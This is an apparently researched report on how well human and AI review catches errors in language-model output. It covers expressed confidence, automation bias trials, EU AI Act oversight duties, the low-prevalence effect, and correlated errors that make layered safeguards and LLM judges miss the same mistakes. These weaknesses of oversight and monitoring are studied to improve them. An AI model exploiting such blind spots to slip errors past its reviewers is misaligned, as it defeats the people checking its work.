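Suppose the insurer's assistant writes 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and an employee has time to check 100. She picks the 100 with the lowest stated confidence.

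| | Informative doubts | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 100 checked answers | 40 | 10 |
| Errors among the 900 others | 10 | 40 |
| Error rate of the unchecked answers | 1.1% | 4.4% |

She does the same amount of work in both cases, but misses four times as many errors with the overconfident model. Since 5% of all answers were wrong, an answer that this model doesn't flag is hardly more likely to be correct than an average one. If she checked 100 answers at random, she would find about five errors.

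In the example, the employee checks 20% of the overconfident model's wrong answers and about 9% of its right ones, so the third step doesn't mean that confident errors get the least checking of all. That stronger claim would be true only if the model were more confident when wrong than when right.

The table also assumes that she recognises every error she checks. If she recognises only 60%, 26 errors escape with the informative model and 44 with the overconfident one. Good signals help less if the reviewer tends to accept what she reads.

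### How readers respond to expressed doubt

Good evidence shows that expressed doubt changes what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot with web search. The answers were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. In two of these groups, some answers began with a hedge. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

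| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Used their own internet search | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 58.4% | 92.9% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 19.1% | 63.9% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 27.0% | 72.8% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 23.2% | 67.9% |

Showing participants an AI answer had the largest effect, because most of them then stopped searching for themselves. Accuracy fell by about ten points, though mainly because half of the AI's answers were wrong, far more than in most products. Hedging in the first person recovered most of that loss. Participants who were shown first-person hedges did their own search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

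Whether people rely on an answer depends heavily on how it is worded. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 52% relied on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on the neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% on "I am certain it's".

Both studies are from 2024, and a newer experiment complicates the first premise. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, again half right and half wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words. Shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them search the web and open the supplied links less often, apparently because they consulted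 the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. A plain "I'm not sure" seems to prompt people to check the answer, but a detailed display can become a substitute for checking.

People probably overstate how much they check AI output. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had based 64–72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, although they clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

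### Doubts that the answer does not show

The second premise can hold for two reasons. A model may have no internal sign of doubt about a wrong answer, as in the confident hallucinations that Simhi and colleagues studied. Or its token probabilities may indicate doubt that its wording does not convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

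Researchers took answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. They showed 122 people the questions with the models' usual explanations and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Another 179 people saw explanations with altered wording and length. Each participant judged 40 questions.

The models' confidence distinguished their correct answers from their errors moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Most readers knew little about the subjects, so they depended on the explanation.

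In this experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident in the model's answers without making them better at judging which were correct. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers trusted the long versions more than the short ones, and trusted both more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Their AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which is no meaningful difference.

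These results allow a more realistic version of the insurer's example. It assumes that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. If the employee could rank the answers by the model's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.75, the lowest 100 would contain about 17 errors. If she ranked them by impressions as weak as those of these readers, the lowest 100 would contain about eight. The gap is smaller than the one between 40 and 10, but she would still find only about half as many errors as she would with the model's probabilities.

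All three models are old, and recent ones vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on short questions, so the second premise may be false for that model there. The premise looks much stronger for long assignments, because GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances on open mathematical problems. An organisation has to test the premise on its own model and task.

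### Wrong advice in medical experiments

Physicians are a harder test of the argument than lay people because they can check advice against their own knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomised trial in Pakistan, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned in *Trust or Verify?*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

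| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger still.

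The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from correct advice helping rather than wrong advice harming. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* partly fills this gap with a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The trial also did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so it shows that trained physicians do worse with wrong advice, but not that a hesitant tone would have protected them.

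An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that people can defer strongly to AI suggestions even without persuasive prose. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

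| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion was a category on a scale, with no fluent explanation to impress these radiologists. A good record over ten cases seems to have been enough to win their trust. The review found no study that directly tested whether confident language makes automation bias worse. Steyvers and colleagues show that such language raises readers' confidence, so it is plausible that it also worsens automation bias in people who review a model's text at work, but nobody seems to have measured this in a trial with professionals.

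Directing reviewers to the model's low-confidence answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 items for which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong, which is where human judgment should have helped most. In the insurer's example, the employee would therefore recognise a smaller share of the errors among the 100 answers she checks.

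### Objections and replies

Besides the model's tone, reviewers can use their own knowledge and other sources to judge an answer. A claims handler who remembers that the excess for TG-204 changed in January will notice that €500 is wrong, however confidently the assistant states it. In the mammogram study, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more as an answer gets harder to verify independently. Outside cues therefore help most when the reviewer knows the subject or can look up the answer in a minute, and help little when the question is unfamiliar and the sources are scattered.

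Some evidence from practice is more reassuring than the experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, since a physician can accept a wrong suggestion and reword it, and similar notes don't show how she would respond to an error.

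*Hedges can make people distrust correct answers too.* In a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that participants opened the cited source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of others. Hedging lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated to the answer, and from 63.3% to 56.7% when it supported the answer. They describe the second drop as small, but it was four answers out of 60, compared with six for the first. With only six participants, the study can't show that hedges mainly reduce misplaced trust. The first-person hedge in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to avoid it.

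A model should hedge according to how likely it is to be wrong, since hedging every answer would give the employee no guidance. Hedging only low-confidence answers would still make her doubt some correct ones, but checking them takes a few minutes, whereas an unchecked error may cost a customer €250.

Methods that make people think first also take time. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Suppose this doubles the time per answer, so the employee checks 50 answers instead of 100. If errors are spread evenly among the flagged answers, then she will find more errors only if her chance of recognising one more than doubles, for example from 40% to over 80%. That is impossible if she already recognised more than half. Ranking the answers makes the method more useful, because the 50 most doubtful ones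 should contain more than half of the errors. Deciding first makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions, such as whether to refuse a large medical claim.

### Better signals

Some remedies change what the model shows the reviewer, most directly by matching its wording to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings for explanations whose tone matched the model's confidence. In those ratings, readers judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When readers overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reviewer can find a better one, so the insurer's employee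 needs the current policy terms as well as a warning.

Matching the wording works only if the model has an internal sign of doubt. Where it has none, developers must improve the model's calibration through training, or the organisation must get a signal from elsewhere. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the second option in a newer trial with a more recent model, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

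Physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning with this help (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. They received both aids together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. This is still the most encouraging result for the insurer, because a rating from other models can flag an answer that the first model states with confidence. The rating will not help if the other models also rate the wrong answer as correct.

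Explanations are a less dependable signal. *Trusting the Tool* cites one study in which they increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A reviewer could easily check an answer against a dated quotation of the sentence that sets the excess at €250, but not against three paragraphs on how excesses work.

The format of a model's advice affects experts too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases with scans. Advice with step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step output is not always safer, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of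 an AI agent that operates a computer. A focus on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify over-reliance. A sequence of sensible actions may look convincing even if the agent started from a wrong assumption.

### Better habits

Other remedies change how the reviewer works. Training is the most common, but 20 hours of it did not prevent a large effect in the first physician trial. That trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the effect. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* concludes from earlier research that automation bias can be reduced but not reliably removed. It lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make the bias more likely.

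General warnings that AI makes mistakes seem weak. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of people already said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so such a warning gives most of them no new information. Respondents disliked general warnings and reacted better to advice to check the results. But the survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show that the preferred messages lead people to check more.

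The order in which people work may matter more. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) followed 77 people through three tasks with a chatbot in which the researchers had planted plausible false information. People who adopted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after verifying the chatbot's reply. Those who adopted many kept returning to the reply. This is a correlation, so being a careful person may explain both the habits and the results.

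Giving reviewers part of the task without the model's answer is a stricter way to keep their judgment independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answered smaller questions that made up the main one. Their accuracy stayed close to the unaided level whether the model was right or wrong. They mostly avoided deferring to the model, but also lost the benefit of its correct advice.

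The insurer can also routinely check some answers that the model does not flag. Without these checks, the employee would see errors only in flagged answers. Suppose she spends 20 of her 100 daily checks on a random selection of unflagged answers. If she recognises every error, then after five days and 100 such checks she should have found about one with the informative model from the first example and four or five with the overconfident one. Counts this small vary by chance, so she may need a few weeks to tell the two models apart.

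## Human review in practice

Reviewers miss errors partly because of confident wording, but their workload, their incentives and the rarity of errors matter too. An organisation largely determines these other factors before review begins.

### Nominal and effective oversight

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. An agency can get around the first kind of rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case. This oversight is nominal, because the outcomes would be the same without the employee.

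Green argues that real discretion often fails too. American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which inflated detention rates. London police judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Reviewers can also take the blame for a bad system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green therefore wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

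Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. His pessimism applies only partly to language models, because a person reviewing text can often look up the answer.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that to reduce risk, a reviewer must have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the errors must be detectable, which omissions often are not.

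### An expert with two minutes per document

Suppose the travel insurer has a claims specialist with 15 years of experience approve every decision letter that its assistant drafts. She has two minutes for each, which comes to 240 letters in eight hours. People read about 250 words a minute, according to *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019), so a 400-word letter takes her about 96 seconds to read. That leaves 24 seconds to check the plan, the excess, the dates and the exclusions.

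| Condition | What it requires | The specialist's position |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her decision can change the outcome | Met, if she can stop a letter |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to see the risk and what to do about it | Met only for errors she recognises from memory |
| Self-control | She can stay attentive and act on her judgment | Doubtful by the 200th letter |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Doubtful if her bonus depends on letters cleared |

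Her expertise helps with the second condition, but she still needs time to open the policy. The insurer could also accidentally weaken her intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report each time they override a system may let doubtful output pass.

Her two-minute reviews still catch some errors. If 5% of the letters are wrong, she sees 12 errors a day, and if she recognises 30% of them, she stops about four. With eight minutes per letter she might recognise 90%, but she would get through only 60 letters. A random 60 would contain about three errors, so she would stop about three. Quick review of everything can catch as many errors as thorough review of a random quarter, but it doesn't justify telling customers that an expert has verified their letter. Thorough review is better if the insurer can pick out the letters most likely to be wrong, or those in which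 an error would be most serious.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes effective oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues quote it from the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances:

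- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 also obliges organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

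This list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well. The item on automation bias is the weakest. Sterz and colleagues note that it singles out one psychological problem among many. Awareness alone is also a modest safeguard, since wrong advice still seems to have misled physicians after 20 hours of training on language models. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so a specialist with two minutes per case might satisfy the five items on paper, and a court would have to decide whether her oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues expect courts to need a clearer definition of effective oversight to decide this.

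These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. They probably will not cover the insurer's letters, because the Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

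### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer with enough time may still miss errors because they are rare. Psychologists discovered this prevalence effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

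Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Suppose each image gives the viewer an amount of evidence that a target is present. Across images without a target, this evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across images with one, the curve has the same width but its mean is d′, the viewer's sensitivity. She reports a target when the evidence exceeds her threshold t. Then

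share of targets missed = Φ(t − d′)

share of false alarms = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d′ = 2.5 and t = 1, she misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other images. If she raises t to 2, she misses 31% and has only 2% false alarms. Her eyesight is as good as before, but she now demands more evidence.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that this is mainly what happens. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were much higher (g = 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, so the true average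 may be lower. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, so experience offers little protection.

A higher threshold is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. With 100 targets in 10,000 images, raising the threshold t from 1 to 2 adds 24 misses but prevents about 1,350 false alarms. That is a poor trade when a miss can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to resolve. Viewers may also give up sooner or stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.

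If the same thing happens when people review text, a more accurate model makes each remaining error harder to catch. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 answers wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors, so 100 reach customers. A better model makes only 100 errors, but the reviewer now misses 30% of them, so 30 reach customers. The better model is still preferable, but an organisation that relied on the old miss rate would expect only 10 errors to reach customers, a third of the true number.

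This effect has not been established for text. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined all used visual search, and the effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In one face-matching task, it appeared only with this feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer. The insurer's specialist seldom learns immediately whether she was right, so rarity might affect her less than it affects people in the laboratory.

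*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), the closest parallel for text, found that people had a harder time spotting errors in higher-quality text. That study used an old model and did not vary how often errors occurred. A direct test would mix the same wrong documents with different numbers of correct ones and compare how many of the wrong ones reviewers find.

### When people and AI do better together

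Human review also reduces accuracy when reviewers change correct answers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers to find out whether people improve on AI overall. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

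On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks that create content | +0.19 (not reliably above zero) |
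| Decisions between set options | −0.27 |

Two tasks from the same study illustrate the first two rows. People alone identified 81% of bird images correctly, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for people with the AI's help. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for organisations that use a model because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

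These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but the pattern seems to hold in newer studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are less certain than the intervals suggest.

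The two analyses show that adding a person doesn't automatically make a system more accurate, so the insurer should compare the letters before and after review. They don't prove that an organisation should remove its reviewers, because average scores usually treat a harmless slip and a dangerous one alike, and a reviewer may be there mainly to stop the dangerous ones.

### Twice as many code changes to review

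Software companies offer the best evidence of how review changes as volume grows, because their systems record every step. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI tools.

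| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and approvals without comment accounted for most of the extra human work. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is generous given that the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. However, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to be merged as others by the same developer in the same month.

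Stable merge and revert rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had added a lot of code that broke immediately, developers would have reverted much more of it. They are much weaker evidence about how well review works. A high merge rate can mean that the code is good or that reviewers approve everything. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix.

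An invented example shows how a steady revert rate can hide a decline in code quality. Suppose 40 of 1,000 merged changes have a defect, and developers find and revert half of them, which gives a revert rate of 2%. Later, 160 of 2,000 changes have a defect, but fewer people read the code, and they find and revert only a quarter. The revert rate is still 2%, although the defect rate has doubled and 120 defects remain in the product instead of 20.

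Nothing in the data shows that this happened. Automated review may have caught as much as the human comments it replaced, or those comments may never have caught many defects. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same developer within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change and found no excess, but they acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company could learn more by asking experienced developers to thoroughly re-examine a random sample of silently approved changes, although the number of defects found would still depend on the reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

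The company isn't typical, because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools. Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated changes got no review, and another in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. Reviewers may well be examining some AI code more closely while letting the rest through.

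### Invented citations in court

Some failures of human review become public through court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically citations of cases that do not exist. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. A few months earlier, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 cases from 35 countries.

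Lawyers and self-represented litigants both filed these documents, but only the lawyers' filings are evidence about expert review, and they count strongly against it. A lawyer can change anything in a filing before submitting it and can look up a citation in about a minute. Invented cases are among the easiest errors to detect, so these lawyers probably missed them because they didn't check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule gives lawyers a stronger reason to check, but it will help less when a filing cites a real judgment that doesn't support its argument.

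The counts do not give an error rate. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database excludes mere allegations, with some exceptions, and does not track all fake citations. A fake that neither the opponent nor the judge notices will not appear in it. Nobody knows how many filings are written with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 0.2% of one million such filings, or about 0.02% of ten million. The increase since the earlier count could reflect more use of AI, more careless review, more vigilant judges or more people reporting cases to the database. The record also omits successful reviews, because an invented citation that a lawyer deletes before filing does not appear in a court decision.

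### Conditions under which review works

The strongest evidence for review is the gain of 0.46 that Vaccaro and colleagues found where people outperformed the AI. The insurer's specialist may outperform the model on unusual claims, even if the model is better at routine ones. Professionals can also correct errors outside the laboratory. Green, though sceptical, cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a risk-scoring algorithm.

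Dividing the work can help more than having a person repeat all of it. *AutoAnalysis* found that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across studies. Sterz and colleagues describe a method that makes the division explicit. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system returns it without human review. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from this set. The method suits classification, such as assigning a claim to a category, better than free text.

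Reviewers also need practice with real failures. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. Similar practice also helped in visual search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

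The insurer could plant known errors among its letters, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching customers. This is a more dependable way to measure the specialist's accuracy than to improve it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. If the specialist finds 35 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56% and 81%. The planted errors must resemble the model's own, including plausible amounts from outdated terms and missing exceptions, and be rare enough that she doesn't start to expect them. The insurer can then repeat the test with four minutes per letter instead of two to see how many more errors she finds with the extra time.

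## What happens when the remedies are combined

Each of the four remedies leaves some errors, so organisations often use several together. Combining them helps more when they miss different errors.

### Four layers that each miss 10%

Suppose an error has to get past four safeguards, and each misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, an error that escapes one safeguard is no more likely than any other to escape the next, so the four together miss 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of errors. The argument is attractive because it implies that mediocre safeguards can be combined into a very reliable system.

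It fails if some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and each layer misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer still misses 10% of all errors (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). But all four together miss

0.9 × 0.02⁴ + 0.1 × 0.82⁴ = 0.045

or about 4.5%, roughly 450 times as many as under independence.

| Layers | Errors that get through, of 10,000, if misses are independent | If 10% of errors are hard |
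|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 676 |
| 3 | 10 | 551 |
| 4 | 1 | 452 |

The first layer stops nearly all the easy errors, so 820 of the 1,000 that escape it are hard. A second layer that catches 90% of errors when tested alone catches only 32% of those that reach it. Letting through only one error in 10,000 would take 35 such layers. Testing each layer separately can't reveal the problem, because each misses 10% of errors whether or not the layers tend to miss the same ones.

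Confident errors are likely to be hard to catch. If the travel insurer's assistant takes the old excess of €500 from the 2024 terms, the grounding check and a reviewer who opens the cited page will both find the figure there. Both safeguards miss the error because they rely on the same outdated document.

### The theory of coincident failures

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. Some critical systems run several programs, written by separate teams to the same specification, and use the majority result. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams work independently.

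Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. Two independently chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over all inputs

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, which is 0.1² = 0.01 in the example with two layers. The variance is 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × (0.82 − 0.1)² = 0.0576, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676, which matches the 676 errors in the table. A variance can't be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

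*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were clearly more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Combining remedies can therefore help a great deal, but an organisation can't work out how much from the reliability of each one.

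### Errors that language models share

An obvious way to add a layer is to have a second language model check the first. To measure how often models make the same mistake, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

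Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies also shared errors. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers agreed, even after accounting for company and, where known, model design.

Suppose a checker answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own. It passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it misses half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it passes 30% of the errors. If it picked its wrong answers at random, it would pass 17%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

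Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of about 8%, a second judge therefore misses around 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% for an independent judge.

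To express how much evidence a panel provides, they divide the number of judges, n, by a factor that grows with the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

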